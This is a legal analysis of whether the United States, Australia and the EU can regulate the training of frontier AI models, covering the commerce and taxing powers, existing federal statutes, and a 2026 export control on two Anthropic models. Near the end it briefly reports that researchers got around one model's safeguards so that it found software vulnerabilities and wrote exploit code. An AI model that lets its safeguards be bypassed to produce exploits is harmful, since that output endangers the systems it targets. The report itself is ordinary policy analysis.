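# Legal Powers to Regulate the Training of AI Models, Not Only Their Release and Use: the United States, Australia and the European Union

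## How a frontier model is made, and how federal constitutions divide power over it

A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI spend months making one, and most legal duties begin only towards the end of that work, when the company offers the model to customers. Whether a government may regulate the training that comes earlier depends first on its constitution. In the United States and Australia, the national legislature can make laws only on subjects listed in the constitution, and the European Union can act only where its member states have given it competence. None of the three has an express power over artificial intelligence. A national or European rule on training therefore needs a legal hook, meaning a fact that brings the conduct under an existing power or law, such as a sale, the developer's status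 as a company, or the use of a particular chip.

### From chips to release

The first input to a frontier model is computing power. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. The main stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent. A law can regulate the manufacture, sale or export of the chips, the data centre and its electricity supply, or the rental contract. Hardware on this scale is hard to hide, and outside firms supply much of it.

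The developer's staff and contractors then gather text, images and other data from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and label some of what remains by hand. Copyright law, privacy law and rules on hiring labellers abroad can all apply to this work, whatever the finished model does.

A model consists of layers of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. During training, the computer passes examples through the model, measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months. The result is a base model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers. Lawmakers usually measure the training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above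 which duties apply. The threshold in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, is 10²⁶ operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). Fifty thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 58 days.

During those 58 days the model is not yet a product and has no customers. A regulator could still attach duties to the computation, the machines or the developer's identity. But a compute threshold determines only whom a statute covers. It does not establish the legislature's power to pass the statute, because none of the three systems lists computation as a subject for national or European law.

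After the main run comes fine-tuning, also called post-training. Developers train the base model further on chosen examples, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones, and alternate this with tests until the model meets their specification. Fine-tuning uses less computing power than the main run and more human labour. It has become more important, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes more of the recent gains to post-training, and to extra computation at the time of use, than to larger models. A law that counted only the main run would miss much of this, so the Californian count includes later fine-tuning. It may still miss some cheap methods, such as distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Sometimes one organisation does the main run and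 another the fine-tuning, and the law must then also settle which of them counts as the developer.

Testing differs in that it produces a result lawmakers can act on. They can require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities, report what it finds, or stop.

The model can't do much work until engineers build it into a system by adding an interface, filters and tools such as web access. The developer may then let its own staff use the system (internal deployment). It may also release the model, either by selling access over the internet or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Other firms build products on it, and the developer keeps updating its own version, so some training continues long after release. By this point there are contracts, advertisements, prices and users, so consumer protection, product safety and liability laws have much to apply to.

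A single statute can use many of these points. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed separate duties on developers before they began training a model, before they used it, and before they released it. It would also have required operators of large computer clusters to check who their customers were and to be able to shut down resources being used to train an advanced model, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly.

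### Where development ends

Writers on AI disagree about what "deployment" means, and the disagreement has legal consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts both internal use and supply to outsiders as deployment, while *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats deployment as the release of a system. California's statute is close to the second view. It defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, except when this is mainly for development or evaluation. But under the same statute, a person becomes a "frontier developer" when they start a large enough training run, and some separate duties concern internal use.

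The most workable place to draw the line between development and deployment is at first use. Development is everything that goes into making a model before anyone uses it, and deployment starts when the developer makes the model available for use, to its own staff or to anyone else. Internal deployment therefore counts as deployment, though many legal definitions leave it out or leave it in doubt. Matteo Pistillo of the research organisation Apollo Research argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) that the EU's AI Act covers it in most cases, but acknowledges that the question is open.

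The period between first use and release can be long. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public got it, Pistillo notes, and a company may keep a model in-house for good. Nor is internal use a milder version of public use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe staff working with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and systems with permission to change code or launch training runs. Developers increasingly use their most capable models in this way to automate AI research, with little outside oversight, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

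Drawing the legal line at a model's first use leaves two difficulties. Kwon and Casper point out that people may move from experimenting with a model to relying on it every day without any identifiable moment of deployment. And when a company uses one model to design the next, the same activity both deploys the old model and develops the new one. A statute that exempts "research and development" might exempt both, depending on its wording.

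### Powers that come from a list

Some legislatures, such as the British Parliament, can pass a law on any subject, including training runs, without pointing to a particular power. Federal constitutions instead divide lawmaking power, usually by listing the central government's powers, called enumerated powers, and leaving the rest to the states.

In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012, Open Casebook edition), a case about President Obama's health insurance law, Chief Justice John Roberts restated the American rule that Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists, such as coining money, establishing post offices, raising armies and regulating commerce among the states. If no listed power supports a federal law, the law fails, even if it infringes nobody's rights. Free speech and similar protections matter only once the government has shown that it had power to act. The states, by contrast, have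 a general power to govern, known as the police power, and need no grant from the federal Constitution. The Tenth Amendment, reprinted in GPO's *Reserved Powers* (2012), reserves to the states or the people whatever the Constitution neither delegates to the nation nor forbids to the states. So a state legislature can start from the presence of the computers on its territory, while Congress has to connect the training run to a listed power.

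Congress's listed powers are broader than they look. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court upheld Congress's creation of a national bank, which no clause mentions, as an appropriate means of carrying out powers that Congress did have. Chief Justice John Marshall observed that the Tenth Amendment omits the word "expressly" (text reproduced by Open Casebook). By the same reasoning, Congress would not need a listed power over AI training if controlling training were an appropriate means to an end within its powers.

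Whether a federal law is valid can depend on which power is used to support it. The Affordable Care Act required most Americans to hold health insurance or make a payment. Chief Justice Roberts concluded that Congress could not impose this requirement as a regulation of commerce, because it forced people into a market they had stayed out of, but the Court upheld the payment as a tax. Lawyers defending a federal rule on training could likewise argue that any of several powers supports it, and would need to succeed on only one.

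Australia follows the American pattern. Section 51 of its constitution lists about forty subjects, called heads of power, on which the federal parliament can make laws, and the state parliaments keep a general power over the rest. The EU is not a state, but its treaties contain a stricter version of the same idea. Under the principle of conferral, in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU may act only within the competences its member states have given it, and they keep all others. EU legislators must base each law on a specific treaty article, and the EU's Court of Justice can annul a law based on the wrong one.

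Where both levels of government have power, their laws can conflict. In the United States, valid federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. This happens when the federal statute expressly provides for it, when the two laws conflict, or when federal rules are so complete that they leave no room for state ones. In Australia, section 109 of the constitution makes a state law invalid to the extent that it is inconsistent with a Commonwealth law. In the EU, national courts must set aside national law that conflicts with Union law, and in many fields member states may legislate only to the extent that the Union has not. In all three systems, a federal law that exceeds the legislature's powers displaces nothing, so a doubt about federal power over training is also a doubt about federal power to override state rules on training.

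### Power without a statute

A legislature may have the power to regulate training and not use it. California is the clearest example. Its legislature had the general power of a state and passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, a much narrower measure built on transparency, followed a year later, according to a later analysis for the California State Assembly. The SB 1047 duties that SB 53 left out are missing because of a political decision, which a future legislature and governor could reverse by ordinary statute. A national legislature that lacks power over training has to rely on another of its powers, leave the matter to the states, or seek a constitutional amendment.

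A September 2025 bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would cover developers who make advanced systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", Kwon and Casper report. Drafters use such phrases to tie a statute to the constitutional power behind it. This one also leaves courts to decide whether it covers a model that its developer keeps in-house.

Even when Congress clearly has a power, the president or an agency can normally use it against private parties only if a statute grants it to them. The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) is a recent example. President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency law that lets the president "regulate" imports. Nobody doubted that Congress could set tariffs, and the government conceded that the president had no inherent power to do so in peacetime. Six justices held that the 1977 law did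 not authorise the tariffs. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to use clear words when it delegates a highly consequential power. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought that ordinary statutory interpretation was enough.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to a federal licensing scheme for frontier models. They find that no agency has existing authority to restrict the development of frontier AI. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 invoked an older statute, the Defense Production Act, which concerns supplies for national defence. President Trump revoked the order before anyone had challenged it in court, so how far the Act extends is unsettled. Similar limits apply in Australia, where ministers cannot create new duties for private developers without the authority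 of an Act, and in the European Union, where the Commission depends on powers in the treaties or in EU legislation.

### Four developers

Very different laws can apply to the same training run, depending on who carries it out and why. Suppose four developers, each working within the territory of the government concerned, train one model each with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations, so that the size of the run doesn't explain any difference in their legal treatment.

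- The seller is a company that will sell access to its model over the internet, to customers at home and abroad.

- The internal user is also a company, but no outsider will ever use its model. Its staff will use the model to write software and to design the next one, and the company earns its income from other products.

- The volunteers are an unincorporated group whose members pool their own machines and will give the weights away. They have no company, no payroll and no price. At this scale they are the hardest of the four to imagine, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that decentralised training has reduced the dependence of many AI projects on large central facilities.

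- The university is a public institution that trains its model for research. It publishes its findings and sells nothing.

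## The United States: Congress's power over interstate commerce

A federal rule on training would most likely rest on Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce "among the several States". But training a model is a way of making something, and for about forty years the Supreme Court held that making things was not commerce.

### From sugar to wheat

In *United States v. E.C. Knight Co.* (1895), the federal government tried and failed to undo a merger that had given one company about 98 per cent of the country's sugar refining. Chief Justice Melville Fuller reasoned that commerce began only after manufacture had ended, so refining was a matter for the states even if the refiner meant to sell everywhere. Congress then tried to regulate factories indirectly, with a 1916 act that barred goods from interstate shipment if the factory had used child labour. In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918),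 the Supreme Court struck down the act by five votes to four, holding that the goods were harmless and that the act's real aim was to control how factories made them. If those decisions were still good law, Congress could not require tests during a training run, or even ban the interstate sale of a harmless model because its developer had skipped them.

The Court abandoned the rule during the New Deal. *NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp.* (1937) concerned a steelmaker that had dismissed union members at a Pennsylvania plant, which shipped about three-quarters of its output to other states. The Court held that Congress could regulate labour relations inside the plant because a strike there would have disrupted trade well beyond Pennsylvania. Four years later, in *United States v. Darby* (1941), the Court overruled *Hammer*. It held that Congress could keep lumber out of interstate trade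 if the mill underpaid its workers, and could also order the mill to pay them the minimum wage. The law was valid even though Congress cared more about wages than about lumber. A modern equivalent would be a ban on selling access across state lines to models trained without the required tests, backed by a direct duty on developers to run those tests.

*Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) extended Congress's power further, to goods that nobody sold. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had a federal allotment of 11.1 acres of wheat and sowed 23. He argued that the excess was for his own farm. The Court upheld the penalty for the excess because farmers who grow their own wheat don't buy any, and the combined choices of all such farmers affected the national price even though one farmer's choice did not. A company that trains a model for its own staff instead of paying another company for access is in much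 the same position as Filburn.

### The modern test

Courts now sort federal commerce laws into three categories, which the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Lopez* (1995). Congress may regulate the channels of interstate commerce, such as highways, air routes and fibre-optic cables. It may regulate the instrumentalities of that commerce, such as trains and aircraft, along with people and things that move between states. It may also regulate activities that substantially affect interstate commerce, even if they take place wholly inside one state. Mark Pittman, a federal trial judge in Texas, went through these categories in a 2024 case on distilling spirits at home. The federal government's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, by Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, reprints his opinion.

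A rule on training inside a single data centre would usually have to rely on the training's substantial effects on interstate commerce. The leading case is *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), in which two Californian patients used home-grown marijuana that state law allowed and federal law banned. Six justices held that Congress could apply the ban to them. Five of the six joined the majority opinion, and lower courts have taken most of the modern test from it.

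A court first asks whether the regulated activity is economic. The *Raich* majority used a 1966 dictionary's definition of economics, "the production, distribution, and consumption of commodities". If the activity is economic, the court considers the combined effect on interstate commerce of everyone who does it, not just the person in the case. The court needs to find only that Congress had a rational basis for believing this effect exists, which is a very easy test to meet.

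Congress may regulate activity that isn't economic, as part of a wider scheme, if leaving it alone would undercut the regulation of an interstate market. Justice Antonin Scalia, who agreed with the result in *Raich* but not with all of the reasoning, traced this power to the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws for carrying out its other powers. His account matters for the distilling cases now before the Court.

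### Where the power stops

Since 1937 the Supreme Court has rarely found a federal law to be outside the commerce power. *Lopez* was the first case in almost sixty years in which it did so. A student had taken a gun to school in San Antonio, and the government argued that guns in schools lead to crime and poor education, which in turn harm the national economy. Five justices refused to "pile inference upon inference". Possessing a gun near a school was not economic activity, the statute banning it required no proof of a link to commerce, and Congress had made no findings about such a link.

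Congressional findings alone would not have made the law constitutional. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), Congress had collected extensive evidence that violence against women imposed costs on the economy, but the Court still struck down a federal right for victims to sue their attackers. The Court reasoned that if such costs were enough, Congress could regulate all violent crime.

Under *NFIB v. Sebelius*, Congress also cannot use its commerce power to force people into a market. Chief Justice Roberts rejected the argument that it could do so because almost everyone would need health care eventually, and wrote that Congress could not control people now because of "prophesied future activity". This limit should rarely affect a rule on training, because nobody has to train a frontier model, and someone who starts a training run is already doing what Congress wants to regulate. The limit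 would matter more for a law that ordered software companies with no AI business to begin safety research.

*Lopez* and *Morrison* pose a greater difficulty, because the usual case for regulating training is about harm. Supporters argue that a dangerous model could help someone attack a power grid or make a weapon, causing vast economic losses. Even if that is plausible, the Court rejected the same form of argument in both cases. A federal statute would be more legally secure if it rested on the market in AI models. With that link to commerce, Congress can regulate to protect safety, just as it regulated lumber to protect wages.

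### A training run under the test

A frontier training run depends on interstate trade from the start. The developer buys or rents chips made mostly abroad, so Congress's power over foreign commerce is also relevant. The developer gathers data from computers in many states. Its electricity usually comes from a grid that crosses state lines, though most of Texas has a separate grid, and a data centre there might use only Texan power.

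These inputs alone may not be enough. In *Jones v. United States* (2000), a man had thrown a petrol bomb into his cousin's house in Indiana, and federal prosecutors charged him under an arson statute that covered property "used in" interstate commerce. They argued that the house qualified because it had gas from outside the state, a mortgage from an Oklahoma lender and insurance from a Wisconsin company. The Court unanimously held that an ordinary private home was not "used in" commerce. The decision interpreted the statute rather than the Constitution, but the Court chose the narrow reading partly to avoid doubt about whether the statute was constitutional. A company's data centre is much easier to describe as a place of business than a private house, and a university's cluster falls somewhere between the two.

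The model that a training run produces is better evidence that Congress can regulate training. Developers sell access to models across the country, so a model is a commodity in the *Raich* sense and training is its production. If the model is meant for sale, applying the commerce power to its training is hardly more difficult than applying it to the production of steel or lumber.

The argument for regulating a model that stays in-house is that it replaces access the company would otherwise buy. If a company's staff write software with their own model, the company buys less access from Anthropic or OpenAI. Congress could rationally conclude that many companies doing this would change the price of access and the demand for chips. The Court in *Wickard* had to aggregate the effects of many farms because each was tiny, but aggregation may hardly be necessary here, given the size of a single frontier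 training run.

An in-house model can also enter the market quickly. In the Texas distilling case, the government quoted Scalia's statement in his *Raich* opinion that home-grown marijuana is "never more than an instant from the interstate market". The same is true of model weights, because the company can decide to sell them or a thief can copy them. If Congress regulated the sale of frontier models, it would have good grounds to argue that exempting in-house models would leave a gap in the regulation.

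There is no comprehensive federal scheme of that kind yet, and a sceptical judge might interpret the requirement strictly. Pittman held that the commerce power did not support the ban on home distilling, although a federal act already required alcohol businesses to have permits and regulated bottling, labels and unfair competition. In his view, that act was not comprehensive enough because it neither controlled how much alcohol distillers produced nor aimed to support or eliminate the national market. By that standard, a law that only required AI developers to test and report would probably not be comprehensive enough either.

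Judge Pittman's approach is hard to reconcile with *Raich*. If producing a commodity is economic activity, Congress shouldn't need a comprehensive scheme to regulate its production. No higher court has ruled on the point, because the government dropped its commerce argument on appeal. Pittman's reasoning therefore binds no other judge, but a lawyer challenging a training law would cite it.

### What the drafters could add

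Congress can protect a statute from constitutional challenge by adding a jurisdictional element, which requires the government to prove a link to interstate commerce in each case. After *Lopez*, Congress amended the gun law to cover only guns that had moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affected it. Federal appeals courts have upheld the amended law. Almost every gun meets the new requirement, so the law still covers nearly as many guns as before.

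The choice of link to interstate commerce would greatly affect which AI training runs a statute covered. The phrase "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", from the September 2025 bill in Congress, leaves it unclear whether in-house models are covered. A statute that instead covered training "on computing hardware that has moved in interstate or foreign commerce" would apply to nearly every large run in the country, paid or unpaid. The weakness of this wording is that almost everything has crossed a state line at some point. When the Supreme Court declined to hear *Alderman v. United States* (2011), a case about body armour, Justice Clarence Thomas objected that such reasoning could let Congress ban the possession of practically any object. A third option is to cover any run that "affects" interstate commerce, which would extend the statute as far as the constitutional power allows but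 leave the courts to decide the hard cases.

A careful drafter would probably use several of these as alternatives, so that the government could rely on whichever it could prove. The statute should also allow a court to strike out one and leave the others in force.

Congressional findings would also help if they covered the relevant economic facts. In their *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Alt, Grossman and Shapiro attack *Raich* and stress that the *Wickard* Court had an agreed factual summary of the wheat industry, while the *Raich* majority accepted much weaker support. They want courts to insist on evidence again. Congress could prepare for that by recording how many companies train models for themselves, how much they would otherwise spend on access, and how often model weights are leaked or stolen. Testimony about catastrophe would do less to support the statute's validity, since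 the Court in *Morrison* struck down a statute despite extensive congressional findings.

### Two decisions in December 2025

The Corporate Transparency Act, a law against anonymous shell companies, requires companies to tell the US Treasury who owns them, whether or not they trade across state lines. In 2024 a federal district court in Alabama held that Congress had no power to pass the Act because it regulated the "non-commercial act of incorporation", which the court considered local (Thomson Reuters, *11th Circuit Upholds Corporate Transparency Act*). On 16 December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, reversed the decision.

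Judge Andrew Brasher wrote that the Corporate Transparency Act regulated economic activity because it was "directed at the ownership and maintenance of corporations", as quoted in *Corporate Transparency Act, source of BOI reporting mandate, held constitutional* (2025) by WICPA, an accountants' association. The Eleventh Circuit looked at how companies operate after their formation and held that Congress could rationally find an aggregate effect on interstate commerce, according to the law firm Cranfill Sumner's *The Eleventh Circuit Upholds the CTA, But the Compliance Picture Remains Unsettled*.

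The government could use similar reasoning to defend a federal duty on companies to register large training runs, even for companies that never sell a model. The ruling gives less support to a duty to stop training, because the act only required companies to report information. It gives no support to imposing either duty on a group that has no company. After the ruling, a Treasury rule still exempted domestic companies from the act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CTA Update*. The challengers have petitioned the Supreme Court, with support from 25 states in the *Brief of Amici Curiae State of West Virginia and 24 Other States* by McCuskey and Williams (2026).

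The Supreme Court declined that same month to hear a challenge to *Raich*. Canna Provisions, a Massachusetts cannabis company, and three other plaintiffs had asked the justices to overrule the case, arguing that Congress could not ban marijuana grown and sold within one state under that state's rules, as the *Dallas Express* reported in *Supreme Court to Decide Dec 15 If It Will Hear Landmark Challenge*. Granting review takes four votes, and a refusal sets no precedent, so the only safe conclusion is that *Raich* still binds the lower courts.

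### The power to tax, and whiskey at home

Congress could also tax training. After *Hammer*, it imposed a ten per cent tax on the yearly profits of companies that knowingly employed children. The Court struck that down as well, in *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co.* (1922), because the supposed tax was really a penalty. It later upheld the payment in *NFIB* because that payment was modest, required no proof of wrongdoing, and was collected by the ordinary tax authorities.

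A charge on each unit of training computation could meet those conditions. It would probably count as an excise, a tax on an activity. The Constitution places few limits on taxes. Congress can't tax exports from a state, must apportion direct taxes among the states by population, and must keep excises uniform across the country, as the Constitution Annotated's *Overview of Taxing Clause* explains. The tax would make training more expensive without forbidding it. It might be more useful as a source of information, since developers would have to keep records of their training runs and report them.

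The distilling cases concern how far Congress can go, beyond imposing a tax, to make sure that people pay it. Federal law has taxed spirits since the 1790s, and since the 1860s it has also banned stills in homes and in adjoining sheds and yards. Offenders risk five years in prison. In *McNutt*, a Texas case, hobbyists argued that Congress had no power to impose the ban. John Ream, who runs a brewpub in Ohio and wants to make whiskey for himself and his wife, brought a similar case.

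The Fifth Circuit ruled for the hobbyists on 10 April 2026. Judge Edith Jones reasoned that the ban was an "anti-revenue provision" that could not help to collect a tax, because it stopped people from making the thing that Congress taxed. She also thought that it intruded on the states' police power, because the government's argument would also let Congress ban working from home on the ground that home workers might hide their income. Eleven days later the Sixth Circuit upheld the same ban in *Ream*. Judge Raymond Kethledge wrote that stills are easier to hide in houses than in licensed distilleries, and that Congress had acted after decades of evasion.

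Both sides rely on an 1867 congressional report, which estimated that seven-eighths of all spirits escaped the tax. Alt and colleagues, who represent Ream, point out that large commercial distillers committed most of the fraud it describes, and that two inspectors told the committee they had never found an illegal still hidden in a house. The government cites other testimony about a still in the cellar of a house. The evidence against home distillers in particular looks fairly thin, though courts have usually required little evidence to uphold a federal law.

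The Supreme Court agreed on 19 October 2026 to review *McNutt*, and the hobbyists' main brief is due by 13 January 2027, according to the docket for *Department of Justice, et al., Petitioner v. Scott McNutt, et al* (2026). The Court agreed to consider whether the ban is necessary and proper for carrying out the power to tax. That question does not include the commerce power or the future of *Raich*.

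Ream did raise both in his petition. He asked the Court to overrule *Raich*, or at least to hold that the commerce power does not cover "local, noncommercial conduct". The government replied that no appeals court had considered the commerce argument in either case and that it was "no longer advancing" that argument. In *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues asked the justices to hold Ream's petition until they had decided *McNutt*. The justices were due to consider the petition on 16 October, but the Supreme Court's docket for *John Ream, Petitioner v. Department of the Treasury, et al* (2026) showed no order on it as of 26 November. This is consistent with the justices holding the petition, but they have not said that they are.

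*Raich* might still come up in *McNutt*. *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (Alt, Grossman and Shapiro, 2026) objects that the government has never disowned its commerce argument, and that the generous standard it now uses to defend the ban under the taxing power comes partly from *Raich*. The objection has merit. The Court cited *Raich* for that standard in *United States v. Comstock* (2010), and under both powers Congress relies on the Necessary and Proper Clause to control something that is neither a tax nor interstate trade.

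If the government wins *McNutt*, Congress will be able to ban some kinds of production to protect a tax on the rest. It might then tax training and forbid large runs outside registered data centres, because inspectors could not easily measure the computation elsewhere. But the government has told the justices that upholding the distilling ban would not allow laws without a similar history of evasion, and a new tax on training would have no such history.

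A narrow win for the hobbyists would rule out most bans of this kind but not lesser duties. Pittman expressly left in place the rules on registration, approval and inspection of distilleries. He also suggested that Congress could probably have restricted the location of stills if it had taxed the stills themselves by capacity, as a committee proposed in 1867. By analogy, a tax on the capacity of a computing cluster would support controls on the cluster better than a tax on finished models.

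A ruling that tightened the meaning of "necessary" or "proper" for every federal power would have the widest effect. Lower courts would then have to reconsider how much local, unpaid activity Congress can control in support of a national market. The same could happen if the Court took up *Ream* and overruled *Raich*. Even then, most frontier training would probably remain within federal power, because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is very different from a home distiller with a five-gallon still. Ream's lawyers accept *Wickard* as a case about commercial farms. In *Br. of R. Barnett as Amicus Curiae* (2026), Randy Barnett, the law professor who argued *Raich* for the patients and lost, asks the Court at a minimum to exclude home distilling for personal consumption.

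### The four developers

On the law as it stands in December 2026, Congress could probably regulate training by all four developers, with very different degrees of safety.

- The seller is an easy case. It produces something for a national market, so *Jones & Laughlin* and *Darby* support both duties during training and a ban on selling a model trained in breach of them. Its position would hardly change if *Raich* fell.

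- The internal user is probably covered as well, because its model replaces one that it could have bought. *Wickard* is the main authority, and the company's spending and commercial purpose make the argument stronger than it was against Filburn. The greater risk is a badly worded statute that covers only models "for use in interstate commerce".

- The volunteers sell nothing, but a free model can take customers from paid ones, and under *Raich* producing a commodity is economic activity even if no one sells it. If their machines are in several states, they also exchange data across state lines throughout the run. Congress could regulate those exchanges as a use of the channels of commerce, whatever happened to *Raich*. A group whose machines were all in one state would have a better chance of escaping.

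- The university is the least certain. Being a public body doesn't exempt it, since *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985) allows Congress to apply general commercial regulation to state institutions. Its lawyers would argue that research is not commerce, and would recall the *Lopez* majority's worry that the government's reasoning would let Congress control education. Against that, the university has bought or rented an enormous quantity of chips to make something that other organisations sell. Under *Raich* Congress should win, particularly with a statute tied to the chips. If the Court confined the commerce power to commercial conduct, the university would have the strongest claim of the four to be outside it.

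## The United States: what existing federal statutes reach before release

Congress could probably regulate training by all four developers, but no federal statute requires any of them to get permission before they start. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) reviews many older laws that the government might use to track or license frontier AI, deliberately including some far-fetched ones. It concludes that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. The older laws mostly let agencies ask for information or control dealings with foreigners.

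### Laws that let the government ask questions

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on supplies for national defence, has come closest to covering training directly. Section 705 lets the president demand information from private businesses, whether or not they sell anything, by regulation or subpoena, to help administer the Act. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally uses the section to survey industries that matter to defence, and it last surveyed American AI in 1994, Bullock and colleagues note. By late January 2024, under President Biden's executive order, the department had begun to require reports from AI companies. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, described a survey that made companies tell the government "every time they train a new large language model".

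That September the Bureau proposed a permanent version. Anyone in the United States who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to do so within six months, would have had to notify the Bureau every quarter. The Bureau would then have asked about the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. The rule would have covered all four developers, and the government would have known about many runs before they began. But the Bureau would have had no power to refuse or delay a run. The penalty for wilfully refusing to answer under section 705 is up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, a small sum for a frontier developer.

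The Bureau had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Section 705 is also one of the parts of the Act that Congress has to renew. The 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so any new survey depends on a later extension.

Critics of Biden's order argued that the Defense Production Act is about production and not restriction. Bullock and colleagues thought this argument legally dubious. It does look weak against a reporting duty, since a developer that files a report can carry on training, but it would be much stronger against a licensing requirement.

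The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also require companies to provide information. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce". A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause them substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC can demand documents and testimony when it suspects a breach. Under section 6(b), it can also order companies to file special reports without suspecting one.

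In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). Anthropic has said the investigation could force it to change the design of its models. A consumer protection case can therefore affect development, although it starts from what a company sold or promised.

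The FTC has made companies destroy models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without proper consent, and the company had to delete the models it had trained on those pictures. In principle, the FTC could ask a court to stop a training run that used data obtained by deceit, or that broke a public promise about testing. It would struggle to stop a run if the only objection was that the finished model might be dangerous, because it would have to show that a model nobody had used yet was likely to injure consumers.

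The seller is therefore the most exposed of the four developers. The internal user has customers for its other products, but they have little connection with the in-house model. The FTC Act probably does not cover the volunteers, because it applies to associations only if they are organised for profit, or the state university, which can argue that it is not a "person" under the Act.

### Laws that need a foreign party

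Export controls restrict the movement of goods, services, technology and information across borders (Cremean, 2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for such movements and refuse to grant it. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. The rule does not treat permanent residents as foreign persons.

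Export controls could let the government regulate work inside a laboratory. If model weights were a controlled technology, a developer would need a licence before a Canadian engineer on a work visa could handle them. But American citizens and permanent residents could carry out the same training run without a licence, because their work would not involve an export.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) also requires a foreign element. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and may then block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. President Biden's 2023 order relied on IEEPA when it told the Commerce Department to seek reports from American cloud companies about foreign customers who trained large models. IEEPA would be hard to use against an American company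 training a model on its own machines with its own money.

IEEPA also exempts "informational materials" under the Berman Amendment. Two federal judges relied on this exemption in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok, and a developer could argue that it covers a model or its answers. *Learning Resources* is a weaker objection to a ban on selling access to foreign customers than to tariffs. The provision behind the tariffs expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" certain foreign transactions, and such a ban would be much closer to those words than a tariff was.

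### The controls on Mythos and Fable

The Commerce Department first used export law to restrict access to AI models in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

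On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company for particular exports without public rulemaking. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the Bureau had earlier sent such letters to Nvidia about products for China. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it, anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

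Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and an order about foreigners in effect withdrew them from the American market.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could do the same. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the threat grave and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave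 no details of the danger.

Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets the Bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. The regulation concerns listed countries, such as China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds against foreign persons regardless of country.

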